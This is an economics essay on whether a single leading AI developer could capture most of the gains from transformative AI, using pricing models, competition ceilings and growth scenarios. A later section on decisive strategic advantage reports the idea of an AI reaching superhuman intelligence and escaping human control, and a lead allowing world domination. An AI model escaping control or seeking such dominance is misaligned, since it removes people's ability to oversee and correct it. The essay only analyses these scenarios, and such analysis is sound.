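# Could One Leading Developer Capture Most of the Gains from Transformative AI?

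## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Several companies are trying to build it. If one of them succeeded well before the others, it might charge monopoly prices for access to its systems. It might also keep the best ones to itself and use them to beat firms in other industries. People disagree about how much of the gains it could keep, given competition from rival developers and freely available models, hard bargaining by customers and suppliers, and governments' power to tax and regulate.

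The definition depends on AI's effect on the economy, which can lag far behind its abilities. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe a September 2025 conference where they asked economists to assume what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center": millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in almost every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. One participant, Ben Jones, concluded that the effects of even unlimited intelligence of this kind would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt it.

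### Two claims about the size of the prize

The best-known phrase for near-total capture comes from a 2019 interview that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave to StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter. He said that if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, it could perhaps capture the "light cone" of all future value. In physics, a light cone is the region of space and time that a signal sent now could ever reach, so Altman meant everything humanity might one day obtain. He was defending the limit OpenAI had placed on its investors' returns, and he added that no single group of investors should have so much. He gave no estimate and did not explain how OpenAI would capture this value.

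The rocket company SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public three months later. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) defines that term as the revenue a company would have if it won every potential customer. Lichtenberg's *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (2026) compares the sum with the annual output of the United States. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of SpaceX's total, including $22.7 trillion from enterprise applications. Space and satellite internet, which brought in most of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, make up less than $2 trillion.

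The smaller AI lines show how SpaceX calculated such figures. For consumer subscriptions, it multiplied about five and a half billion people aged ten and over by an average fee of $12 a month to get roughly $760 billion a year. For AI infrastructure, it started from a forecast of the power that data centres will need in 2030 and calculated that AI's share would run 104 million chips. It then assumed that customers rent each chip 80% of the time at $3.33 an hour, the median rate in 2025, which gives $2.4 trillion. Halving the rental price would halve this estimate, and rental prices have been falling. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* gives a rate of about $8 an hour for early 2023.

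The $22.7 trillion equals an estimate of the whole digital economy in 2026 and does not come from such a multiplication. The estimate, by an intergovernmental body called the Digital Cooperation Organization, counts all activity that relies on digital technology or is significantly enhanced or enabled by it. That includes connectivity, cloud services and AI itself, so SpaceX appears to count some spending twice. Much of the rest is business that no seller of AI software could ever bill for. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the conventional enterprise software market will be $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030.

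The filing is weaker evidence for near-total capture than its headline number makes it seem. The number is a generous estimate of total spending, whichever companies end up receiving it. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, SpaceX gives no target year and no figure for the share it expects to win. SpaceX also warns investors that the estimates may prove inaccurate.

### Surplus and who receives it

Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 for an AI system to check a contract, and the computing costs the developer $5. The surplus is the value AI creates for its users minus the cost of supplying it, which is $95 here whatever the price. At a price of $20, the developer makes $15 and the law firm gains $80. Economists call the buyer's gain consumer surplus, which is the maximum buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. The capture share is the fraction of the surplus that one developer keeps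 as profit, here $15 out of $95, or about 16%.

A second customer, a shop, might value the same check at only $30. Serving the shop would create another $25 of surplus and bring the available total to $120. But a developer that must post one price earns more by charging $100 and losing the shop than by charging $30 and serving both. The shop goes without the check, and nobody receives the $25. Surplus lost because a high price prevents a worthwhile purchase is called deadweight loss.

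| Price | Revenue | Profit | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss | Capture share of available surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for everyone | $100 | $95 | $0 | $25 | 79% |
| $30 for everyone | $60 | $50 | $70 | $0 | 42% |
| $5 for everyone | $10 | $0 | $120 | $0 | 0% |
| $100 for the law firm, $30 for the shop | $130 | $120 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

If the developer charges everyone $100, it captures all of the realised surplus but only 79% of the possible surplus, so any capture share needs a note on whether it counts the unrealised part. In this example, the developer can capture all of the possible surplus only by charging each customer what the task is worth to them, which is a form of price discrimination. Competition among equally good developers would tend to push the price to $5. The capture share ranges from zero to 100% across the rows, even though the customers and the technology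 are the same in each.

Revenue is a poor measure of how large the gains from AI are or who captures them. If checking the contract cost $90 in computing instead of $5, a developer charging the law firm $95 would report almost the same revenue as the monopolist in the table, but it would keep $5 of a total surplus of $10. Revenue can therefore be many times larger than anyone's gain from AI.

Profit must also cover the cost of developing the system, which the $5 leaves out. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Its users may well have gained from the service, but the business captured none of that gain as profit that year. Some revenue also goes to suppliers, who may be competitors. Anthropic, for example, agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. A company's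 market value differs from both its revenue and its profit because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn over its whole future.

### Why the wage bill is not a revenue forecast

In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) writes that many heads of AI companies and their investors hold a more definite belief, that the first company to reach artificial general intelligence will collect about $30 trillion a year, roughly what the world now pays its white-collar workers. Graylin, a technology executive who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, thinks they are mistaken. He reports that most of them voice this belief only in private, so readers must take his word for it.

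His public example is SpaceX. He reasons that the world market for software and information technology is worth only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so the rest of the enterprise figure must be wages that the company expects to replace. The filing does not support this inference. SpaceX discusses automating the routine cognitive work of office staff there, but it based the figure on the estimate of the digital economy, not on any count of wages.

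The belief is still worth testing because it is the most natural way to put a dollar figure on the claim that AI could do most office work. If an employer pays a clerk $100 for a task that AI can do for $5, the clerk is the employer's outside option, meaning its best alternative to a deal with the developer. The employer will therefore pay at most $100 for the AI. A monopolist could charge $99, but two developers with equally good systems would undercut each other until the price came close to $5. The $100 wage bill would then become about $5 of revenue. In Graylin's example, AI lets bakeries make ten times as many loaves, and competition pulls the price of a loaf from $4 towards 40 cents. People then have far more bread, but the bakeries take in no more money than before.

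Even the monopolist's $99 may not last, because clerks who lose their work will offer to do the task for less, and whatever they accept becomes the new ceiling on the AI's price.

The wage bill also misstates the surplus. Suppose the displaced clerk finds other work that pays $60. The employer and the developer together gain $95, but $40 of that came out of the clerk's pay, so society is better off by $55. The wage bill can also understate the surplus. The shop with the $30 contract would never have hired a clerk at $100, so its task doesn't appear in wage statistics, but AI makes the task worth doing. Nobody knows how many such tasks there are. If they are very common, the surplus from transformative AI could exceed the present wage bill even if AI companies' revenue stays far below it.

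### Leaders and followers

The leading developer is the firm with the most capable AI systems at a given time. The most capable firm need not be the most profitable. SpaceX tells its investors that physical infrastructure, not models, will set AI companies apart. If that is right, the owner of the chips and power stations could profit more than the owner of the best model.

A follower is a developer that reaches a given capability after the leader, and the follower lag is the time between the leader reaching that capability and a follower offering it. Some followers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and run the model. A customer with suitable hardware can then often use it for little more than the cost of computing, which limits what anyone can charge for a slightly better system.

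No developer is decisively ahead in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, trail them by some months. The leading firms also have stronger unreleased models, so the public rankings may hide a larger lead.

### Three questions that need separate answers

How much a monopolist could take depends on how well it can tell its customers apart, on what they could do without it, and on whether it would earn more by using its AI than by selling it. Athey and Morton, whose conference paper Agrawal and colleagues summarise, assume a monopoly and argue that providers could extract enough to leave countries that import AI worse off, even where the technology raises productivity. Workers in those countries would lose both jobs and buying power.

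Whether anyone stays a monopolist depends on costs, imitation and time, and most of Graylin's case concerns this question. He could be right that competition will drive prices down without showing what would happen if competition failed.

Governments could limit how much the firm keeps by taxing its profits, regulating its prices or breaking it up. Developers could also bind themselves in advance, for example through the proposed Windfall Clause, a pledge to share profits above a threshold such as 1% of gross world product (the combined output of all countries in a year).

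Multiplying the three answers gives the firm's share of the gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monopolist could take 60% of the available surplus, that it has a monopoly for two years out of ten and earns nothing in the other eight, and that the state takes 30% of its profit. Over the decade the firm keeps 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 of the surplus, or about 8%. This assumes that the surplus is the same every year. If Jones is right about the obstacles to using AI, much of the surplus would arrive late, so a brief early lead would be worth less than this calculation suggests, while one that lasted until the slow industries had caught up would be worth more.

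Altman's remark and SpaceX's filing concern the size of the surplus, a fourth matter that settles none of the other three. Even a small share of an enormous surplus would be a fortune, but a larger surplus also gives rivals and governments more reason to seek a share of it. The usual historical benchmark is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. That figure is an average across the economy and does not describe a dominant firm, but a developer that captured nearly all the gains would keep more than 40 times that share.

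## Price theory: how much a monopolist of AI could charge

Even a developer with no rivals loses some customers each time it raises its price. Its share of the surplus depends on how widely customers differ and how much it knows about each of them.

### One price for everyone

Suppose a million customers each have one task for AI, the tasks' values range evenly from $0 to $100, and running the AI costs nothing. The average task is worth $50, so the available surplus is $50 million. At a price of P dollars, everyone whose task is worth more than P buys, and the developer earns an average of P × (100 − P)/100 dollars across all million customers. Its earnings are highest at a price of $50, when half a million customers buy and the developer takes $25 million, or 50% of the available surplus. The buyers' tasks are worth $75 on average, so together they gain $12.5 million, or 25%. The remaining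 25% is deadweight loss, because half a million tasks worth $25 on average never get done.

Economists call this linear demand, since sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. A running cost does not change the shares. If each task costs $20 to run, the most profitable price is $60, and the developer again keeps half of the available gains.

The result changes if a few customers value AI at many times what it costs. Economists often describe such markets with a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage. With an elasticity of 2, the quantity sold at price P is k/P², where k is the size of the market, so doubling the price cuts sales to a quarter. If each task costs c to run, the profit is (P − c) × k/P², which is highest at P = 2c. The available surplus is k/c, the area under the demand curve above cost. The developer sells k/(4c²) tasks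 and makes c on each, for a total profit of k/(4c), or 25% of the surplus. Buyers keep k/(2c), or 50%, and the remaining 25% is lost.

For any elasticity ε above 1, the capture share is ((ε − 1)/ε)^ε. It never exceeds 37%.

| Customers | Best single price | Developer | Buyers | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task worth the same | That value | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear demand | Halfway between cost and the highest value | 50% | 25% | 25% |
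| Elasticity 5 | 1.25 × cost | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Elasticity 2 | 2 × cost | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Elasticity 1.5 | 3 × cost | 19% | 58% | 23% |

A developer can therefore charge a high markup and still have a low capture share. At an elasticity of 1.5, it charges three times its cost, but its capture share is less than a fifth because the customers who value AI most would have paid far more than that price. Nobody knows the demand curve for transformative AI. But a system that could do almost any intellectual work would have customers ranging from schoolchildren to drug companies, and a single price would suit such a varied group badly.

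### Charging customers what the task is worth to them

The developer can capture more of the surplus if it can sort customers by how much they value the task, and even fairly rough sorting would give it most of the surplus. In the linear example, if it can tell whose task is worth more than $50, it charges those customers $50 and everyone else $25, and its share rises from 50% to 62.5%. With n equally wide bands of value, its share is 1 − 1/n + 1/(2n²), which is 78% for four bands and 90.5% for ten.

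A two-part tariff, which combines a fixed access fee with a fee for each use, lets the developer capture more value when one customer has many tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks whose values fall evenly from $100 to zero, again ignoring running costs. At $50 a task, it buys 500 and pays $25,000. If the developer instead charges $50,000 for access and nothing for use, the company does all 1,000 tasks and pays their full value. With running costs, the developer would set the usage fee equal to those costs and collect the remaining value through the access fee.

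This works perfectly only if the developer can set a separate access fee for each customer. Suppose a second company has 500 such tasks, worth $25,000 in all, and the developer must offer both companies the same terms. An access fee of $50,000 drives the smaller company away, and a fee of $25,000 leaves the larger one with half its gains. Either way, the developer collects $50,000 of a possible $75,000. Its best tariff is an access fee of about $14,060 plus $25 a task, which brings in $56,250, or 75% of the total. The usage fee discourages some worthwhile tasks, but it also makes the larger company pay more than the smaller one.

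Anthropic has sold AI in roughly this way. Pricing Innovation's *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply* reports that to use the Fable 5 model, customers on per-seat plans had to pay for tokens, the small chunks of text used to measure usage, on top of their monthly fee. Anthropic described this as temporary, until supply caught up with demand. A shortage of computing capacity would explain the extra charge just as well as market power does.

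A developer that cannot observe what a task is worth to each customer can offer several versions and let customers choose. In the earlier example, a law firm would pay $100 for a contract check, a shop would pay $30, and each check costs the developer $5. Suppose the developer adds a basic version that is just as good for the shop but worth only $40 to the law firm, and prices it at $30. The law firm would gain $10 by buying the basic version, so the developer can charge at most $90 for the full one. The developer then makes $110, compared with $95 from a single price of $100 and $120 if it could charge each customer the most they would pay. The law firm keeps $10 because the developer cannot tell it apart from a shop. Making the basic version less useful to law firms would shrink that $10, so a monopolist has a reason to limit the quality of its cheaper products even when improving them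 would cost nothing. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, applies this theory to AI.

In 2026, leading AI developers each sold several models at different prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens on 17 July. OpenAI charged $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5. Larger models cost more to run, so the prices alone do not show how much of each gap is profit.

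A developer can also influence how much a customer buys by setting how long its AI reasons by default. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a provider that chooses a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user then accepts the default, changes it or leaves. They find that the default affects the amount of reasoning only when users value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise, every user who stays gets the amount they would have chosen themselves. Defaults therefore give a monopolist little influence over how much a large company buys if that company watches its AI bill.

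Sellers usually do not know how much each customer would pay, which limits what they can charge. This protects AI customers less than customers in most markets, because their requests often reveal what they are working on and sometimes what it is worth. Customers can respond by splitting a valuable project into ordinary-looking requests, or by insisting on contracts that forbid the developer to examine their data.

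Resale is another limit. If shops pay $30 for a contract check and law firms pay $100, a shop can buy checks for law firms and charge them $60. The developer can forbid this and look for accounts with implausible traffic, because every use passes through its computers. Reselling the results is harder to stop. A contract check is useful only to the parties, but one customer can buy a piece of software or a market report once and sell it to thousands of others.

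### Whether customers could wait for a lower price

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase explained why even a monopolist might have to charge little more than cost. Suppose the developer sells permanent licences, worth between $0 and $100 to different customers, at $50 each. Once the customers who value a licence at more than $50 have bought one, the developer gains by cutting the price to $25 for the rest, and later to $12.50. Customers who foresee these cuts wait for them. If the developer can change its price quickly and customers lose little by waiting, almost nobody will pay $50, so the developer has to start with a price close to cost. This argument, known as the Coase conjecture, requires a durable product, patient customers with foresight, and a seller that cannot commit to keeping its price up.

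Investors have taken an interest in the idea. MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI Economics*, which discusses what would happen if one developer became a monopoly, recommends an essay by Soren Larson that applies the conjecture to AI.

The Coase conjecture does not fit well with a service sold by use. A law firm that must sign a contract on Friday can't wait until next spring for a lower price. New contracts also arrive every week, so demand stays about the same and the developer is never left with only the customers who are unwilling to pay its current price. Coase noted that a monopolist can avoid the pressure to lower its price by leasing its product instead of selling it, and charging by use is effectively leasing.

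The Coase conjecture fits better when customers pay once for something that lasts. A library that wants its archive translated, or a bank that wants its old software rewritten, can put the project off for a year if it expects AI to become cheaper. The conjecture would also apply to a developer that sold copies of its model outright, so a monopolist has a reason not to sell them.

### The ceiling a rival sets

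So far the customer's only alternative has been to leave the task undone. Now suppose a follower sells a weaker system. The customer compares what is left after paying each developer, and chooses the leader only if

value of leader's output − leader's price ≥ value of follower's output − follower's price.

The follower can cut its price as far as its own cost but cannot stay in business below that. The leader's price therefore has a ceiling:

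leader's price ≤ follower's cost + (value of leader's output − value of follower's output).

If the leader's contract check is worth $100 to a customer and the follower's is worth $80, and each costs $5 to run, the leader can charge at most $5 + ($100 − $80) = $25. At that price, the leader makes $20 of the $95 surplus, or 21%, and the customer keeps $75. When costs are equal, the leader's profit on each task equals the difference in value between the two systems.

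| Value of follower's output | Highest price the leader can charge | Leader's profit | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable follower | $100 | $95 | 100% |
| $50 | $55 | $50 | 53% |
| $80 | $25 | $20 | 21% |
| $95 | $10 | $5 | 5% |
| $100 | $5 | $0 | 0% |

Even if the leader knows exactly what each customer's task is worth, it cannot charge above the ceiling, because the customer would switch to the follower. Competition therefore removes much of the advantage of price discrimination, though the leader can still charge more for tasks the follower's system does badly. How long that system stays worse (the follower lag) depends on costs and imitation.

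The inequality assumes the follower is willing to sell at cost. Competition between two or more equally good followers would push their prices down to cost. A lone follower with some loyal customers might keep its price above cost rather than start a price war, and the leader could then charge more than $25.

People disagree about how much more valuable the leader's model is than the follower's today. The essay *Up the Stack* calls current models "largely undifferentiated", which would put the ceiling on the leader's price close to the follower's cost. Yet prices on PitchBook's list range from $4.25 per million tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5, about twelve times as much. PitchBook argues that the price per token is almost useless for judging what a finished task costs, because the number of attempts and failures matters more.

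A small example shows how both could be right. Suppose the follower charges $5 an attempt and gets half its contract checks right, and a lawyer's time to inspect each attempt costs $10. A correct check then costs the customer $30 on average. If the leader's system never fails but the lawyer still inspects its work, the leader can charge up to $20 for an identical finished product, four times the follower's price per attempt. On tasks where both systems always succeed, the leader could charge no more than $5.

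Even when developers compete, a shared supplier may take gains that would otherwise go to customers. Suppose both developers rent chips from one company, and it raises their running costs from $5 to $65 a task. The most the leader can charge rises from $25 to $85. The leader still makes $20 a task, but the chip company gains $60 and the customer's gain falls from $75 to $15. The economist Justin Wolfers raised this possibility about the chipmaker Nvidia in a podcast interview. Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*, which quotes him, replies that bottlenecks move from chips to energy to data centres, so no single supplier keeps the profit for long. That may be true of the past few years, but each supplier could still profit while its bottleneck lasts.

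### Why falling wages lower the price of AI

Wolfers described a monopoly developer that charges $499 a week to replace an employee who earns $500. He concluded, with what he admitted was mild overstatement, that one developer could come to own nearly all of the economy's output. Aussienomics objects that AI is turning out to complement workers instead of replacing them, and that changes in other markets would reduce the effect. The first objection assumes that AI stays roughly as it is, so it does not apply to transformative AI. The second holds even if AI can replace people completely, because the wage would not stay at $500.

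Suppose 1,000 clerks each earn $500 a week, and it costs the developer $50 a week to have AI do one clerk's work. The developer can't charge more than the clerks' wage. By Wolfers's reasoning, it would charge $499, replace all the clerks and make $449,000 a week. But the wage falls as more clerks lose their work. Assume it falls by $40 for every 100 clerks replaced.

| Clerks replaced | Wage, and highest price for AI | Developer's weekly profit |
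|---|---|---|
| 100 | $460 | $41,000 |
| 300 | $380 | $99,000 |
| 560 | $276 | $126,560 |
| 800 | $180 | $104,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $50,000 |

The developer does best by replacing about 560 clerks, and it earns 28% of what Wolfers' reasoning predicts. It leaves the other 440 in their jobs, even though AI could do the work for far less than their pay, because replacing them would lower the price it could charge on every other sale. Price discrimination does not help much, since every employer could hire a clerk for $276 instead. If displaced clerks could easily find other work at nearly $500, wages would hardly fall and Wolfers' calculation would be about right.

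### A foreign monopolist with two fees

Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), the conference paper behind the warning about countries that import AI, models these effects across a whole economy. In the model, a small country with two sectors buys AI from a foreign monopolist. One sector uses only human workers. The other has many firms selling slightly different products, and AI can do all the work of their unskilled staff. Each of these firms adopts AI completely or not at all. The monopolist charges every adopting firm an access fee plus a usage fee per unit of output. The displaced workers all move to the sector without AI, which pushes down unskilled wages.

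The monopolist can raise its fees only until some firm would rather go back to employing people. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. A firm that goes back avoids the access fee and hires at the new, lower wages, so the displaced workers' poor alternatives make its own alternative better. In symbols, the frontier is

usage fee ≤ m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s.

Here m is the cost of making a unit with people at the new wages, and s is the cost of the skilled staff a firm needs even with AI. The access fee is φ, F is the firm's other fixed cost, a licence fee paid within the country, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between the firms' products.

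In an invented example, each unit requires $20 of skilled labour and $50 of unskilled labour before AI. If wages stayed the same and the monopolist charged no access fee, its usage fee could reach $50 per unit. But if unskilled wages fall by 40% once every firm has adopted AI, producing a unit without AI would cost $20 + $30 = $50, and the limit would drop to $30. If σ is 3 and F is $81,000, an access fee of $19,000 lowers the limit further, to 0.9 × $50 − $20 = $25.

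The frontier also shows why capping one fee may achieve little. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $20, using AI becomes more attractive, and the monopolist can raise the access fee until firms are again on the point of leaving. With wages unchanged, that access fee is about $45,600, more than double the original. At a given national income, the higher access fee also reduces the number of firms the market can support by about a fifth. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator would have to cap both fees.

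In the two-part tariff described earlier, the monopolist did best with a single customer by setting the usage fee at the running cost and collecting everything else through the access fee. That reasoning assumes a fixed number of customers. In this economy, a high access fee keeps firms from opening, so the monopolist generally uses both fees. It relies more on the usage fee where skilled and unskilled workers can easily do each other's jobs in the sector without AI, and more on the access fee where they cannot.

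Displaced workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". Their wages fall when AI arrives, and then their cost of living rises when the monopolist raises its fees. A small fee increase brings back no jobs, because firms have already switched completely and still prefer AI, so it only makes products more expensive and less varied. Economists would usually expect a higher price for a machine to help the workers it replaces, since some employers would hire them back.

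The country as a whole can end up poorer than it was without AI. Athey and Scott Morton split the change in its real income into changes in production costs, product variety and money income. Suppose households spend half their income on the sector that uses AI, and the monopolist charges the $25 usage fee and the $19,000 access fee. Cheaper production then multiplies real income by about 1.25, and reduced variety multiplies it by 0.95. A fall of about 13% in money income would cancel the gain. Money income could fall that far because the fees go abroad and unskilled workers earn less.

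A monopolist's profit can thus exceed the net gain to society. In the earlier example of the clerk who finds other work at $60, society gains $55, but a developer that charges $99 makes $94, or 1.7 times as much.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The developer's profit would count as national income if its owners lived in the country and spent or paid tax there, although Athey and Scott Morton think the model may still be a fair approximation where few people share in that profit. In the main model, the double harm requires all-or-nothing adoption and an AI-using sector that makes up a large enough part of household spending. It is most certain when skilled and unskilled workers are close substitutes in the other sector. If that sector needs them in fixed proportions, displaced workers may lose less from higher fees or even gain. In a simpler version, where the country trades both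 products at world prices and firms can adopt AI by degrees, the double harm can occur only if AI favours skilled workers at moderate prices and replaces them as well at very low ones. Athey and Scott Morton show which way wages and incomes move, but they do not estimate how far or calculate a capture share.

### A monopolist that hires its workers at home

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, change two of these assumptions by having workers in the same country build the AI and letting firms replace staff gradually. Some workers, such as customer service agents, do tasks that AI can take over. Others, such as software architects, can either build AI or work elsewhere. A third group, which includes nurses and teachers, neither does tasks that AI can take over nor builds AI. Its pay rises with total output, and Jackson and Kanik leave it out when they study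 monopoly.

AI and replaceable workers are perfect substitutes in this model, so as long as employers use both, the price of AI must equal the replaceable workers' wage. Selling more AI lowers that wage, and therefore the price of every unit the monopolist sells. To produce more, the monopolist must also hire more builders, which raises the pay of all builders. Both effects lead it to produce less than competing developers would.

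The table shows the size of these effects when the AI made by one builder does the work of four replaceable workers. The two groups are equally large and start with equal pay, as in Jackson and Kanik's monopoly charts. The figures come from solving Jackson and Kanik's equations and do not appear in their paper. Output without AI is set at 100.

| | No AI | Competing developers | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
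| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Pay of replaceable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Pay of workers who can build AI | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| Developer's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In this model, AI could add 25 to output. The monopolist keeps 47% of that, workers as a group gain 27%, and 26% goes unrealised. This is close to the 50%, 25% and 25% split under linear demand, even though the model covers a whole economy with changing wages. The monopolist's share shrinks as AI improves, to 44% when one builder's AI does the work of ten people and towards 30% as that number grows without limit. This is because better AI also makes builders more valuable in the rest of the economy, so the monopolist must pay them more. If AI could build itself without scarce workers, this pressure on the monopolist's share would weaken.

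Before any taxes or transfers, replaceable workers earn 35 under monopoly and 25 under competition, but in Athey and Scott Morton's model, displaced workers tend to lose when AI becomes more expensive. The results differ mainly because of how firms adopt AI in each model. If firms can move a few tasks back to people, a high AI price protects some wages, but if they cannot, it mainly raises the cost of living. Real firms can probably move some tasks back but not others, since giving a translation back to a person is easier than reopening a closed call centre.

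If a government taxed the developer's profit to restore replaceable workers' pay, it would at first raise too little. In Jackson and Kanik's example, when the AI built by one worker does the work of two people, the entire profit covers only 37% of the pay that replaceable workers have lost. It covers 77% when the AI does the work of four people, and the full loss only above about 5.9. Wages start to fall as soon as employers begin using AI, but profit grows much more slowly at first because the monopolist sells little AI and earns a thin margin on it. Below about 5.9, the government would also have to tax the workers who build AI. A tax on those workers alone would always be enough, since they gain more than the replaceable workers lose.

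Forcing the price down to the competitive level would do better still, because it would raise output from 119 to 125 and leave more to share out. Jackson and Kanik assume that a developer facing a 100% profit tax would not care how much it produced and would choose the competitive amount. Any lower rate would leave its price unchanged, because the price that maximises profit before tax also maximises profit after tax. When one builder's AI does the work of ten people, a tax of about 75% would restore replaceable workers' pay in full. But they take AI's productivity as given, and a developer that expected such a tax might have invested less in building the system.

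## Growth models and scenarios: a leader that keeps its best AI for itself

A developer that sells its AI usually leaves part of the surplus to its customers. It could avoid this by using the AI itself. In the strongest case for near-total capture, the leading developer sells weaker systems to raise money and keeps the best one. It uses that system to improve its AI further, design machines and build factories, until its industry is bigger than everyone else's combined.

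A developer that keeps its best system for itself gives up the money it could have earned by selling it. Whether that pays off depends partly on how much rivals learn from a product they can buy. Suppose a developer could make $100 billion a year by selling a system, but rivals would copy it in six months, ending the profit. Using it only in-house would make $60 billion a year, but rivals would need two years to match it because they couldn't examine it. Selling would earn $50 billion in total, and secrecy would earn $120 billion. If rivals needed only nine months to match the secret system, secrecy would earn $45 billion and selling would be better.

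### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. People often linked the idea to a "hard takeoff". *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) describes this as an AI reaching superhuman intelligence in a relatively short time and escaping human control. Even a short lead could then be decisive, because the leader would be too far ahead to catch by the time a rival built a similar AI.

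Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower transition could end the same way. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He judged that a great power with a 30-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world, so the equivalent lead in the AI era would be between about four months and three years. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would get that far ahead. The project could use all the ideas that others published as well as its own secret ones, so it would not have to invent more than everyone else combined.

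In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world produces 100 important ideas a year, a project with 100 secret ones is a year ahead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks. A project that makes all its own discoveries can keep its lead in time. Similarly, if two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, they stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, though the distance between them grows. But a project that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research speeds up along with everyone else, and its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be far enough ahead.

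### Davidson's growth argument

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, just by growing faster than the rest. Over recent history, most economies have grown roughly exponentially, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AI that could do all mental and physical work would change this, because an economy could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, so the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

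He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant that sets how much size adds to growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. With k = 0.01, an economy of 60 starts out growing at 60% a year and an economy of 40 at 40% a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
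|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 1.65 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

After 18 months, the larger economy has grown from 60 to 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600, and the smaller one from 40 to 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. By then, the larger economy needs only a month to double. Its output would become infinite at 20 months, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

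The smaller economy stays ten months behind throughout. It reaches 60 after ten months, and 100 ten months after the larger economy does. The gap in size explodes because the larger economy doubles more and more times in each ten months. A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives a slower example. At today's growth rate of 3%, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead will equal seven doublings, and the leader will be 128 times as large.

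### Trade, missing industries, copying and precedent

These calculations assume that each economy grows only from its own output. But countries that trade freely with one another grow more like one big economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while the rest of the world kept trading, its share would fall to 10% within a year under the same equation. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

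Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States 72%. The comparison only weakly supports a forecast, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far below half. His other route looks easier, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

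Davidson does not think a leading country's dependence on trade defeats the argument. No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips, for example, spans many countries. Cutting off trade might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Its trading partners would know this, so they might agree to a deal that let it pull ahead without any break in trade. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

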